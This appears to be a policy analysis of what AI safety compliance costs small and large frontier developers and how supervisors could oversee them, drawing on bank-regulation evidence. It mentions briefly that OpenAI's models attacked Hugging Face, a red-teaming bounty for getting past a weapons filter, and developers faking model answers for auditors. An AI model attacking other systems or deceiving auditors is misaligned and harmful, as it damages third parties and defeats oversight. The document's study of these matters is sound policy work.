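Across American business, compliance costs do not simply fall with firm size. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2024) combines descriptions of each occupation's tasks with data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. It estimates that the average firm spends between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent of its wage bill on regulatory tasks, depending on how broadly one defines them.

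The share of wages spent on compliance was highest at firms with around 500 employees, 47 per cent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than at the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1 per cent of wages on compliance, firms with around 500 employees would spend 1.47 per cent and the largest about 1.25 per cent.

Trebbi and colleagues found two reasons for this pattern. Large firms save money by giving the work to specialists, as the fixed-cost argument predicts. Small firms spend little because the law exempts them from many requirements. Softer enforcement against small firms did not explain the pattern.

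The smallest firms therefore spend little partly because they have exemptions, so their spending doesn't show what they would pay under the same rules as everyone else. The estimates also leave out the cost of setting up a compliance system, including the cost of learning the rules, and this probably burdens new firms most.

A size threshold can put the heaviest burden on the firms just above it. If California's full set of duties cost $10 million a year, a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would pay almost none of it. One with $510 million would pay about 2 per cent of its revenue, and one with $50 billion would pay 0.02 per cent.

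### Staying below the threshold

Firms near a threshold can avoid the extra cost by not growing. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rules for American banks with more than $10 billion in assets and further rules for those with more than $50 billion. The ratio of banks with $10 billion to $11 billion in assets to banks with $9 billion to $10 billion fell from 1.09 before the act to 0.42 afterwards.

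Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used this crowding to estimate what the rules cost. A bank that would otherwise hold $11 billion in assets gives up some profit by shrinking to just under $10 billion, so it will shrink only if the rules would cost it more than that. The number of banks that shrink, and how far they shrink, therefore show how much banks think the rules cost them. Banks did not crowd below $20 billion or $40 billion, where no rules changed.

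They put the cost of crossing $10 billion at 0.41 per cent of annual profits, and the cost of crossing $50 billion at another 0.11 per cent. With profits of about 1.6 per cent of assets, a bank with $50 billion pays

$50 billion × 1.6% × 0.52% ≈ $4.2 million a year

Surveys had put the cost of Dodd-Frank at 1.8 per cent of profits in one case and 9.9 per cent in another, between 3 and 19 times the lower estimate. Lawmakers who rely on companies' own estimates of what a rule will cost may therefore get a figure that is far too high. The lower estimate covers only what the act added for banks above $10 billion, so it doesn't measure a small bank's total burden. Part of it is lost income rather than paperwork, because one rule that starts at $10 billion caps the fees banks earn on debit cards.

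When regulators moved the threshold, banks began crowding below the new ones instead. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) examines a 2019 reform that replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. Crowding below $50 billion faded, and banks grew past that point at roughly twice the previous rate. New crowding appeared below $100 billion and, more weakly, below $250 billion. Banks still crossed both of these thresholds. Five grew past $100 billion after the reform, compared with four before it, although these numbers are too small to prove much.

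Inflation pushes firms over a fixed threshold even if their business has not grown in real terms. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in June that bank trade associations had asked the Federal Reserve to raise its thresholds for this reason and to index them in future. A fixed revenue threshold of $500 million would also fall in real terms, to about $372 million in today's money after ten years of 3 per cent inflation.

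AI developers probably have less reason than banks to stay below a revenue threshold. Suppose a developer with $490 million in annual revenue keeps 30 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, and crossing the threshold costs it $10 million a year. Another $100 million in sales would bring in $30 million of profit, leaving it $20 million better off after that cost. It would gain by staying below the threshold only if it expected less than about $33 million in extra sales. Fast-growing AI companies add that much annual revenue in weeks.

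A compute threshold is easier to stay under, because a developer can train with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations without losing sales if better methods make the model just as good.

### What each kind of safety work depends on

AI safety work includes tasks whose costs have little in common. Some come with having a laboratory at all, others recur with each model, and others grow with the number of people who use the product:

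| Work | To be ready at all | For each new model | For each extra million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Staff who can run and interpret them | Most of the cost | Almost nothing |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards) | A small team or an outside contract | Most of the cost | A little, as users find new tricks |
| Securing the weights | Most of the cost | A little | More servers that hold a copy |
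| Monitoring | Software, rules and reviewers | Some adjustment | Most of the cost |
| Incident reporting | A procedure and someone on call | Almost nothing | More incidents to investigate |
| Outside audit | A review of management and security | A review of tests and release decisions | Little |
| Documentation | A template | Most of the cost | Almost nothing |

Only the costs in the first column are fixed for each firm, like the cost of a small bank's compliance officer. Testing costs depend on the number of models released, so a large developer that releases ten models pays for ten times as many rounds of tests as a small one that releases one.

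### Tests and red-teaming

Running a standard test is cheap for a frontier developer. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks for AI agents, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community pages. The project's cheapest benchmark cost an average of $13 per run. The researchers skipped one combination of model and benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

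*Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents behave safely in everyday tasks, lists costs of $50 to $500 per model. Some of these figures look too low, since at the prices in the same table, testing the most expensive model would have cost about $1,050. That is still a trivial sum for a company.

Repetition makes testing more expensive. An agent may succeed once and fail the next time, so a reliable result takes several runs. Eight runs of every combination in the $40,000 project would cost about $320,000. A development cycle may also need dozens of passes through a software benchmark, each of which can cost more than $2,200 (*EarlyEval*, 2026). Fifty passes at that price would cost $110,000.

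Most of these benchmarks measure general ability. Tests for dangerous capabilities can cost much more, especially when they involve people. If researchers paid 150 novices $2,000 each to attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model's help, the payments alone would total $300,000.

Testing also becomes more expensive as models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that agents need more tokens to complete tasks that take people longer, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. A developer that economises on testing may miss things its model could do with a larger token budget, and so think the model is safer than it is. This is a particular worry if small developers are the ones that have to economise.

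Someone also has to keep writing harder tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less. If a new set had 100 tasks of 40 hours each, and three people attempted every task at $100 an hour, timing the tasks would cost $1.2 million. No small developer would want to pay that alone, but the tasks need to be timed only once for the whole industry.

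Red-teaming is harder to price because most of it happens inside companies. In one public example from February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get past a filter that blocked questions about chemical weapons, and paid $55,000 in total to the four people who passed every level. A small developer could afford such prizes, but it would also need staff to judge the entries and repair the filter, and a less famous company might attract fewer skilled attackers.

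### Security, monitoring and incidents

Securing a model's weights comes closest to a fixed cost, because the thief's skill determines how much protection they need. Suppose this takes ten specialists at $400,000 a year each. They would cost any laboratory $4 million a year, but they would make up a sixth of the staff at a laboratory with 60 people and 0.2 per cent at one with 5,000.

A small developer that rents its computers from a cloud company gets some protection as part of the rent, but it still has to decide who may copy the model's weights and check that nobody else has. Once a developer publishes its weights, it can stop paying to keep them secret. The duty to protect weights therefore costs open-weight developers much less, but it does nothing to prevent misuse by people who download the model.

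The cost of monitoring rises with use. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that filters for dangerous questions and answers added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run its model. At that rate, a developer that spent $1 million a year running its model for customers would have paid $237,000 for the filters, and one that spent $10 billion would have paid $2.37 billion. Both would have paid the same share, so this part of the cost does not put the small developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic has since described a much cheaper version.

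People have to write the monitoring rules and investigate the alarms, so a start-up with few users pays more per user for this work. A developer also needs to monitor the agents it runs internally, and that cost depends on how many it runs, so a research laboratory with no customers could have a large bill.

Incident reporting costs little until something happens. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. California's shortest deadline is 24 hours. A small developer can meet these deadlines with two or three people taking turns on call, but staffing one post around the clock would take about five full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours.

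Investigating an incident can take much more work than reporting it, but the main outside inquiry so far was small. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after its models attacked Hugging Face. That is 18 days of work, or $36,000 at $2,000 a day. The figure is low because the inquiry was narrow. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove anything not already public. Goyal and colleagues also say the attack did not trigger California's duty to report, because the law defines a critical incident too narrowly to cover it.

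### Outside audits and documentation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance and gives the most useful estimates of audit prices, though with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | How the auditors work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rely largely on what the company tells them, over weeks or a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Gather direct evidence over several months | $1 million or more |
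| 3 and 4 | Have continuous access and verify technical claims for themselves | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For the latter, it gives the example of companies whose systems were at most three months behind the best available at some point in the past year. This test is based on what the models can do, not on revenue.

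The cheapest audit, at the first level, may be the wrong one for a small developer, because the auditor might not notice that the company's practice differs from its documents. A second-level audit can detect negligence and sloppiness, which are more likely than elaborate fraud in an overworked start-up. It would cost at least $1 million, which is 5 per cent of revenue for a developer with $20 million in revenue and 0.2 per cent for one with $500 million.

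Audits also take up employees' time. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), yearly audits can quickly go out of date in this industry, but frequent ones interrupt the people who build the models. Software that collects the evidence automatically reduces these interruptions, but a small firm would have to build or buy it first.

Documentation is the cheapest duty if the regulator supplies a good form. The European code includes a Model Documentation Form to make compliance easier, according to interface, a European think tank. Most of the answers describe the model, so a developer with ten employees has about as much to write as one with ten thousand. The smaller developer may even find the work easier, because whoever fills in the form probably works in the same room as the person who trained the model.

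### Official estimates

The European code doesn't estimate the cost of compliance, saying only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the code's safety and security chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Past spending is therefore an uncertain guide, and even the largest developers may not yet have spent as much as full compliance requires.

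The closest official figure comes from Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which estimated in 2024 that compliance for a high-risk system costs roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year after that. High-risk systems, such as software for choosing whom to hire, are a separate category in the AI Act, and the duties that apply to them differ from those of frontier developers.

The same caution applies to two figures that often appear in debates about the act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that compliance could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost, or reach €400,000 for some types of system. Applying the percentage to a $140 million training run would give a compliance cost of about $24 million, but the estimate was not about such models.

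The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a general-purpose model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. At the highest rate, compliance for a $140 million model would cost about $1.9 million. The Future Society is an advocacy group that was arguing for stricter rules, and its estimate was for a draft by the European Parliament, not the final act. Still, the estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor for compliance to be a large share of the investment.

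California lawmakers dropped yearly outside audits from SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed them for developers with more than $100 million in revenue. At the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a first-level audit would have cost a developer at that threshold roughly 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of its revenue, which is noticeable but not ruinous.

### Sharing the work

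Developers and researchers pay for many of the same tests several times. The article on Hugging Face describes a laboratory, a university group, an auditor and a journalist all running the same benchmark on the same model, because earlier users published a single score without the detailed results. The project Every Eval Ever offers a common format for sharing them. If two groups could use each expensive result, the cost per group would halve.

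Shortening the tests helps less than it once did. Researchers have cut the computing needed for some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but the best reduction for tests of agents is only about 2 to 3.5 times. Shortened tests may also be unsuitable for safety, because a test could still rank models correctly while leaving out the one task that reveals a danger.

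Public computing could also reduce compliance costs for small developers. The bill that became SB 53 included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster in California that would support AI research and safety testing. The plan depended on funding from the legislature.

A developer may be able to save on an audit by giving the auditor more access. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each network's size, its access to the model's internals and the number of queries it could make. More queries and a larger network helped more than internal access in estimating bias in a simple classifier, but internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had faked its model's answers.

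In some audits, then, a developer can keep its model closed and pay for more testing instead, but in others no amount of testing makes up for the missing access. Open-weight developers give everyone that access for free. Most of the models in these experiments were tiny, so the amount of extra testing needed to replace access would probably be different for a frontier model.

Firms that modify an existing model can reuse some of the base developer's results. Suppose the base developer trained its model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and found that it still couldn't help a novice make a weapon. A start-up that spends $10,000 teaching the model tax law can reasonably rely on that finding. But it should repeat any test showing that the original model refused dangerous requests, because its changes may have weakened those refusals. The refusal test is usually the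 cheaper of the two. The start-up also needs new capability tests if it adds material or tools that the base developer did not try.

Banks' experience suggests that hiring consultants does not remove the disadvantage of being small. In the survey by Siems and Ross, the smallest banks spent between 50 and 64 per cent of their consulting money on compliance, compared with 19 to 30 per cent at the largest. Hiring a consultant saves a small bank a full-time salary, but the consultant still has to learn how the bank works.

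### Whether a frontier developer can plead poverty

For a laboratory with little revenue, it is fairer to compare a fixed cost with the training budget than with revenue. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes estimates of $50,000 for the training run of GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. By these estimates, a $300,000 audit would have cost six times as much as training GPT-2, 14 per cent of the cost of training GPT-3 and 0.7 per cent of the cost of training GPT-4.

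The same comparison works for the thresholds in current laws and proposals, using the earlier estimates of training costs:

| Developer's largest project | Computing cost | First-level audit ($300,000 to $600,000) | Full programme ($10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at 10^26 operations | $140 million | 0.2 to 0.4% | 7% |
| Model at 10^25 operations | $14 million | 2 to 4% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned open model | $10,000 | 30 to 60 times the project | 1,000 times the project |

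A developer that can pay for a training run at California's threshold can afford an audit and a serious set of tests. The extra 7 per cent for the $10 million programme is well within the uncertainty of a frontier model's training budget, though the developer might still complain about it. Safe Superintelligence could have paid for ten years of the programme with about 3 per cent of the money it had raised by spring 2025.

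The complaint is more reasonable at 10^25 operations, which gives some support to David Sacks's objection to that threshold. A start-up with a $14 million model could pay for an audit but not for all the safety work a leading laboratory does. Most fine-tuners could not afford a full programme.

Some developers have computing power but little cash. A university group might receive free time on a public supercomputer and have no budget for auditors. The organisation that provides the computing could include the cost of safety tests in its grant. A start-up that has already spent its investors' money also lacks cash, but it could have planned for the duty before it began training.

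The comparison will also change as chips get cheaper. If the price of computing fell by three quarters, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $35 million and the $10 million programme would add 29 per cent to that cost. The developer would have a better case for relief, although its model would be no less dangerous.

Small firms can be short of qualified testers as well as money. Few people know both how AI models work and how someone might make a biological weapon, and a large laboratory can outbid a small one for them. Even a start-up with enough cash may wait months for a tester. Longer deadlines or a public testing service would help with this more than a lower fee would.

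### From higher costs to exemptions

Small firms do often pay more per dollar of business, but that alone doesn't justify exempting them. If a duty costs C and lowers the yearly probability of a harm H by d, it is worth having when

d × H > C

Suppose a $1 million audit lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. It prevents $2 million of expected harm, whether the developer earns $20 million or $50 billion. If the developer could cause at most $50 million of damage, the same audit prevents only $100,000 of expected harm and isn't worth its price. The developer's revenue therefore matters only if it helps the legislator estimate the harm, or if the duty would drive the developer out of business.

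If the audit would close a start-up whose products bring the public $5 million a year in benefits beyond the cost of providing them, the public loses those benefits. But it also avoids all of the start-up's expected harm, which is $10 million a year in this example. An exemption would keep the start-up open and leave the public to bear that risk, since a firm that can't afford an audit usually can't pay for the damage from a disaster either.

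A legislature can help small developers with the cost of audits without removing the duty to have them. It could pay for the audits. For 20 small developers at $1 million each, that would come to $20 million a year. Taxpayers would then be subsidising private companies to build risky products, and some of those companies would later become very rich. A loan that the developer repays once its revenue passes a certain level would avoid part of that problem.

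Relief could also vary with the kind of compliance work. Cost is a poor reason for SB 53 to exempt small frontier developers from its risk assessment duties, because testing a model costs little compared with training it. The fixed-cost argument for relief is much stronger for weight security, but a model's weights are no less dangerous when stolen from a small laboratory, so small laboratories need cheaper protection that works just as well.

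## Can supervisors watch everyone?

Audits and tests take up supervisors' time as well as developers' money. The third banking reason for proportionality is that an authority with few staff shouldn't spread them evenly, but send them where another hour of work prevents the most expected harm. If H is the harm a developer could do, and d is how much one more hour of supervision lowers its yearly probability, then

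value of an hour = H × d

At a large bank H is usually so big that it settles the matter, but d varies too. The first hours at a firm tend to uncover the obvious faults, and later hours find less. Suppose supervisors have already spent 2,000 hours this year at a large AI laboratory, and none at a small one that also has a dangerous model:

| Where the next hour goes | Possible harm | Drop in yearly probability | Expected harm prevented |
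|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory, after 2,000 hours | $10 billion | 1 in 10 million | $1,000 |
| Small laboratory with a dangerous model, first hour | $1 billion | 5 in 1 million | $5,000 |
| Small developer chosen at random, if 1 in 100 has such a model | $1 billion for that one | 5 in 1 million for that one | $50 |

With these invented figures, a supervisor who knows which small laboratory to visit will find the next hour worth five times as much there as at the large one. At a small developer chosen at random, the hour is worth only a twentieth as much as at the large one. A shortage of staff therefore favours concentrating on large developers partly because they are easy to find. If supervisors could identify the dangerous small developers with little effort, they would do better to spend the next hour there.

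### Staff, budgets and powers

The United States has a little over 4,000 insured banks. Federal and state agencies employ several thousand examiners to supervise them, very roughly one per bank. Agencies that supervise AI have far fewer staff, but they also have far fewer large firms to watch. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts five laboratories at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI.

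The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the bodies that supervise AI developers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order corrections and fine developers. It can also make a developer withdraw a model from the market. The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

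The office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, or about seven for each of the five laboratories (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Eight think tanks want 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). National authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement of the wider Act (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), but by March only eight member states had told the European Commission which body would be their point of contact.

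The American centre that tests frontier models has less money and much less power. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding.

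| Supervisor | Known resources | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 staff in its evaluation unit | Demand documents and access to models, order corrections or withdrawal, impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | Test open models, and closed ones with the developer's cooperation |
| US federal centre | $10 million a year | Test models that companies share voluntarily |
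| California | Staff of existing state departments | Receive incident reports and risk summaries; the attorney general can seek fines from large frontier developers |

Neither Britain nor California has both the money and the legal power to supervise developers well. The British institute has the resources to study models closely, but a parliamentary committee listed the lack of a power to stop dangerous systems among the gaps in British law. California can require reports from developers, but the Carnegie Endowment says the state needs more capacity to evaluate models. Without it, officials may be unable to tell whether a developer's risk assessment is any good.

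### How many models there will be

The workload grows quickly if supervisors have to examine every model above a compute threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2026 (90 per cent interval 51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 (12 to 38). The projection of about 30 that Maldonado cited comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which also gave low and high scenarios of 10 and 80 for the start of 2027.

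Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, is the best count to compare with these forecasts. It has 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. To reach the median forecast, developers would have had to add 44 models over the following eighteen months, about twice the average pace since GPT-4 crossed the threshold in 2023.

The forecasts for the higher threshold may have been too high. In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that companies have held back from larger runs because a run of 10^27 would occupy a company's chips for months and might require it to link data centres in different places, while reasoning and other methods offered cheaper improvements.

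Nobody outside the laboratories can be sure of the count. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates on its list as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from test scores, using a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model it estimates at 2 × 10^26 could therefore be below California's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if developers try to stay just under a threshold, regulators may audit how those developers train their models, which would use up government resources without making anyone safer.

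Supervisors would also have less work than the number of models suggests. The 33 models on the list come from only 12 developers, and much of what a supervisor would inspect, such as security and staff vetting, is the same for all of a company's models. For example, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. 凤凰网 reports that Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The additional Claude models would not give supervisors another company to visit.

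That holds only while the models come from a few companies. Epoch AI doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately. If they were counted, there would be far more models than any supervisor could examine one at a time.

### What closer oversight would cost

California has an official estimate for a more intensive kind of supervision. In January 2026, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative to create an AI Safety Commission. The commission's seven members and their staff would register frontier companies, review their plans for preventing harm, investigate and audit them, and sometimes delay expanding a system's capabilities. They would also certify independent evaluators and issue emergency orders.

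The commission would cover companies that do substantial AI research in California, pass a size test, and control AI systems above a capability threshold. The size test would use factors such as valuation, capital raised and spending, so a rich laboratory with no revenue could pass it.

The office expected all this to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, though it cautioned that the figure depends on how many companies the commission regulates. Suppose the budget is $30 million and each specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads. The commission could then employ 120 specialists if it spent the money on nothing else:

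| Companies covered | Budget per company | Specialist time per company |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3 million | 12 years |
| 100 | $300,000 | 14 months |
| 1,000 | $30,000 | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | 3 days |

Twelve specialists could get to know a laboratory well. Three days might be enough to read a start-up's documents and run a few tests, but not to find out whether its staff follow their own procedures.

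Finding 120 capable supervisors would be harder than funding them, since the laboratories want to hire the same people. The initiative would charge companies up to 0.5 per cent of their revenue from California each year, so one company with $6 billion in revenue there could pay for the whole $30 million budget.

### What supervisors can see from a distance

American banks of every size file a standard report each quarter on what they own, owe and earn, and on borrowers who have fallen behind. Software can use these reports to pick out banks that seem to be in trouble, as it can with Britain's credit unions, so examiners know where to look first.

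Small AI developers file nothing comparable, and their accounts would not reveal a dangerous model. There is also no agreed measure for models like the capital ratio for banks. Test scores come closest, but a developer can choose which ones to publish. Supervisors may also have less time to act on a warning. Loans usually go bad over months, while thousands of people can download a dangerous model on the day of its release.

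Supervisors can be badly informed even about the largest developers. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the European Union learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

### Cheap ways to watch many developers

Registration would at least tell the authorities who the small developers are. The authorities could then rely partly on other people to notice problems. The AI Office has opened one channel for complaints from the public, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. AI Founders expects 36 officials to mostly respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically.

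Supervisors can reasonably rely on complaints to monitor a popular product, because millions of users may notice its faults. If a laboratory has no customers, warnings are most likely to come from its own employees. But at a firm of six people, others may soon work out who made a confidential complaint.

Collecting incident reports takes few resources, but somebody has to read them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, one of California's important early decisions is how to sort information about incidents. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. A small developer could use them to check its own systems for the same faults, at no further cost to the state.

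Cloud companies could report customers who buy enough computing to train a powerful model. Few companies would have to report, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, though some of that is for their own use. Requiring reports of any training run above 10^24 operations (about $1.4 million at the prices assumed earlier) could reveal a new developer well before it reached California's threshold. The requirement would miss developers with their own chips, and a $10,000 fine-tuning job would look like ordinary business.

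The reports would also contain commercial secrets. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, so a duty to describe customers' work in detail would require it to study its competitors. A first check would need only the customer's name and the amount of computing power. Hosting sites could also use the download counts they already keep to report which new models are spreading fastest.

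Automated testing could then narrow the search. For an open-weight model, the supervisor can download the weights and run the tests without the developer's help. Suppose 10,000 small developers each publish a model, 20 of the models are dangerous, and an automated test catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest:

dangerous models flagged = 20 × 90% = 18

harmless models flagged = 9,980 × 2% ≈ 200

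If a specialist needs 40 hours to examine each flagged model, examining all 218 would take about 8,700 hours, or a year's work for five people. Examining all 10,000 this way would take more than 220 people. However, the test misses two dangerous models, and no one has yet shown that an automated test of weapon-making or hacking ability can be this accurate. Testing a closed model also requires either the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access, and the American centre has no such power.

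### Lighter checks or no duties

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter of this kind. Developers above the threshold would notify the regulator, which could then look more closely through model evaluations and risk assessments. The results would help determine what precautions the developer must take. A cloud company's report or an automated test could start the same process for developers below the threshold.

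Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a broad law could divert officials from the most serious risks. This is a good argument against making thousands of start-ups submit long safety plans that officials have to review. It has less force against a duty to register, keep test records and report serious incidents, because officials need not read the records unless a complaint or a test result gives them a reason to.

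If nobody ever checks, however, honest developers will bear the cost of the rules and careless ones will ignore them. The earlier example of a developer with $5 million in assets gives a rough idea of how many inspections are necessary. It saves $175,000 a year by skipping a safeguard, and it cannot pay a fine of more than $5 million. If q is the yearly chance of an inspection that would catch it, the threat of a fine works only if

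q × $5 million > $175,000, so q > 3.5%

For 1,000 such developers, the supervisor would have to make more than 35 inspections a year. A richer developer could pay a larger fine, so a smaller chance of inspection might deter it. Small developers may therefore need random inspections more often than you would expect from their size, although each inspection can be short.

As in banking, a shortage of staff justifies lighter checks on small developers, but not exempting them. If two people spent three weeks on each inspection, five inspectors could carry out about 35 a year. Exempting the 1,000 developers would save roughly the inspectors' five salaries, but it would leave the supervisor with no right to inspect any of those developers, even after a warning.

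## How many small banks can fail together

Light checks on small firms are safest if the firms fail separately. Suppose each of 1,000 small banks has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten banks fail in a typical year, and more than 25 fail in fewer than one year in 10,000. Now suppose no banks fail in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a property crash gives every bank a 10 per cent chance of failing. The average is still ten failures a year, but about 100 banks fail together in a crash year. A supervisor who examined the banks one by one would estimate the same 1 per cent risk in both cases.

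Economists use the term "too many to fail" for cases where so many similar small banks fail together that the damage and the pressure for a rescue match those from the failure of one very large bank.

### When healthy banks run out of money

*Too many to fail*, by Acharya and Yorulmazer, explains why a regulator may rescue banks that fail together when it would have let each one fail alone. A companion paper, *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* (2007), analyzes the mechanism for any number of banks. In its model, the government insures the banks' deposits, and outside investors have cash but are less skilled than bankers at managing a bank's loans.

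When one bank fails, healthy banks compete to buy it and pay what its loans are worth. That money covers part of what the government owes depositors. But every further failure puts another bank up for sale and removes a possible buyer. Eventually the healthy banks cannot pay full price for all the failed banks.

Suppose there are ten banks. Each bank's loans are worth $100 million to another bank but only $80 million to an outside investor, and each healthy bank has $40 million to spend.

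| Banks that fail | Cash of the healthy banks | Price of a failed bank | Who buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $320 million | $100 million | Healthy banks |
| 3 | $280 million | $93 million | Healthy banks, at a discount |
| 4 | $240 million | $80 million | Healthy banks buy three, outsiders one |
| 6 | $160 million | $80 million | Healthy banks buy two, outsiders four |

When three banks fail, the buyers get a bargain, but the loans stay with people who can manage them, so the regulator has no reason to intervene. When four fail, one bank goes to outsiders and $20 million of value is lost. The regulator could prevent this by letting that bank's owners keep it, but it would then give up the $80 million sale price and have to find the money for depositors elsewhere. If raising $80 million in taxes does $8 million of damage to the economy, the rescue is the better choice. The regulator keeps rescuing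 banks until the next rescue would cost more than it saves.

Governments do seem to behave this way. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study of 33 banking crises between 1977 and 2002. When a single bank failed, the authorities usually found a private solution, and shareholders and managers bore the losses. In system-wide crises, governments issued broad guarantees, closed very few banks and usually bore part of the cost.

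### Why banks copy one another

Bankers can foresee all this when they decide whom to lend to. In a simplified version with two banks, each fails with probability p. If they lend to different industries, their failures are independent. If they lend to the same industry, they fail together or not at all. Let S be what a rescue is worth to a bank's owners, and G the profit from surviving and buying the other bank cheaply. The owners' expected gain is

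different industries: p² × S + p × (1 − p) × G

same industry: p × S

Lending to the same industry pays better whenever S is larger than G. If p is 10 per cent, copying raises the chance that both banks fail from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, although neither bank has become more likely to fail.

Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have a stronger incentive than large ones to copy other banks. When a large bank fails alone, its competitors may be unable to afford it, so the government may rescue it anyway. A small bank that fails alone is easy to sell, and its owners lose their investment. They can hope for a rescue only if many other banks are in trouble at the same time.

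Bankers would not believe a government promise never to rescue a group of failing banks. If they did believe it, S would be zero and copying would gain them nothing. But they can work out that once four of the ten banks have failed, keeping the promise costs $20 million and breaking it costs $8 million. Economists call such a policy time inconsistent, because the government has good reason to announce it and later to abandon it.

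The government could instead make rescues less attractive to owners by taking most of their shares. That reduces S, but only up to a point, because owners left with a tiny stake have little reason to run the bank well and may favour projects that benefit them personally. Acharya and Yorulmazer therefore prefer giving healthy banks public money to buy the failed ones. In their model this costs the public no more than a rescue, and it increases G, the reward for still being solvent when others are not. That gives bankers a reason to differ from their competitors. The policy only works if some banks are still healthy.

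### What a limit on bank size would change

Chari and Phelan (2014), in *Too Correlated to Fail*, argue that breaking up giant banks would not solve the danger they pose. If a hundred small banks each hold a scaled-down version of a giant bank's loan portfolio, a crash that would have ruined the giant ruins all hundred, and the government faces the same losses and the same temptation to step in.

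Their example has many small banks that can lend to home buyers in New York or Florida. A dollar of mortgages returns $1.50 unless the borrower defaults. Normally 10 per cent of borrowers default, but in a state where house prices collapse 30 per cent do. The government pays off all the bad mortgages if more than 25 per cent fail nationwide, and taxes the banks to cover the cost. If every other bank lends only in New York, the remaining bank's return on each dollar is as follows:

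| Event | Probability | It lends only in New York | It splits its loans between the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collapse | 90% | $1.35 | $1.35 |
| Collapse in New York | 5% | $1.50, less the tax | $1.50, less the tax |
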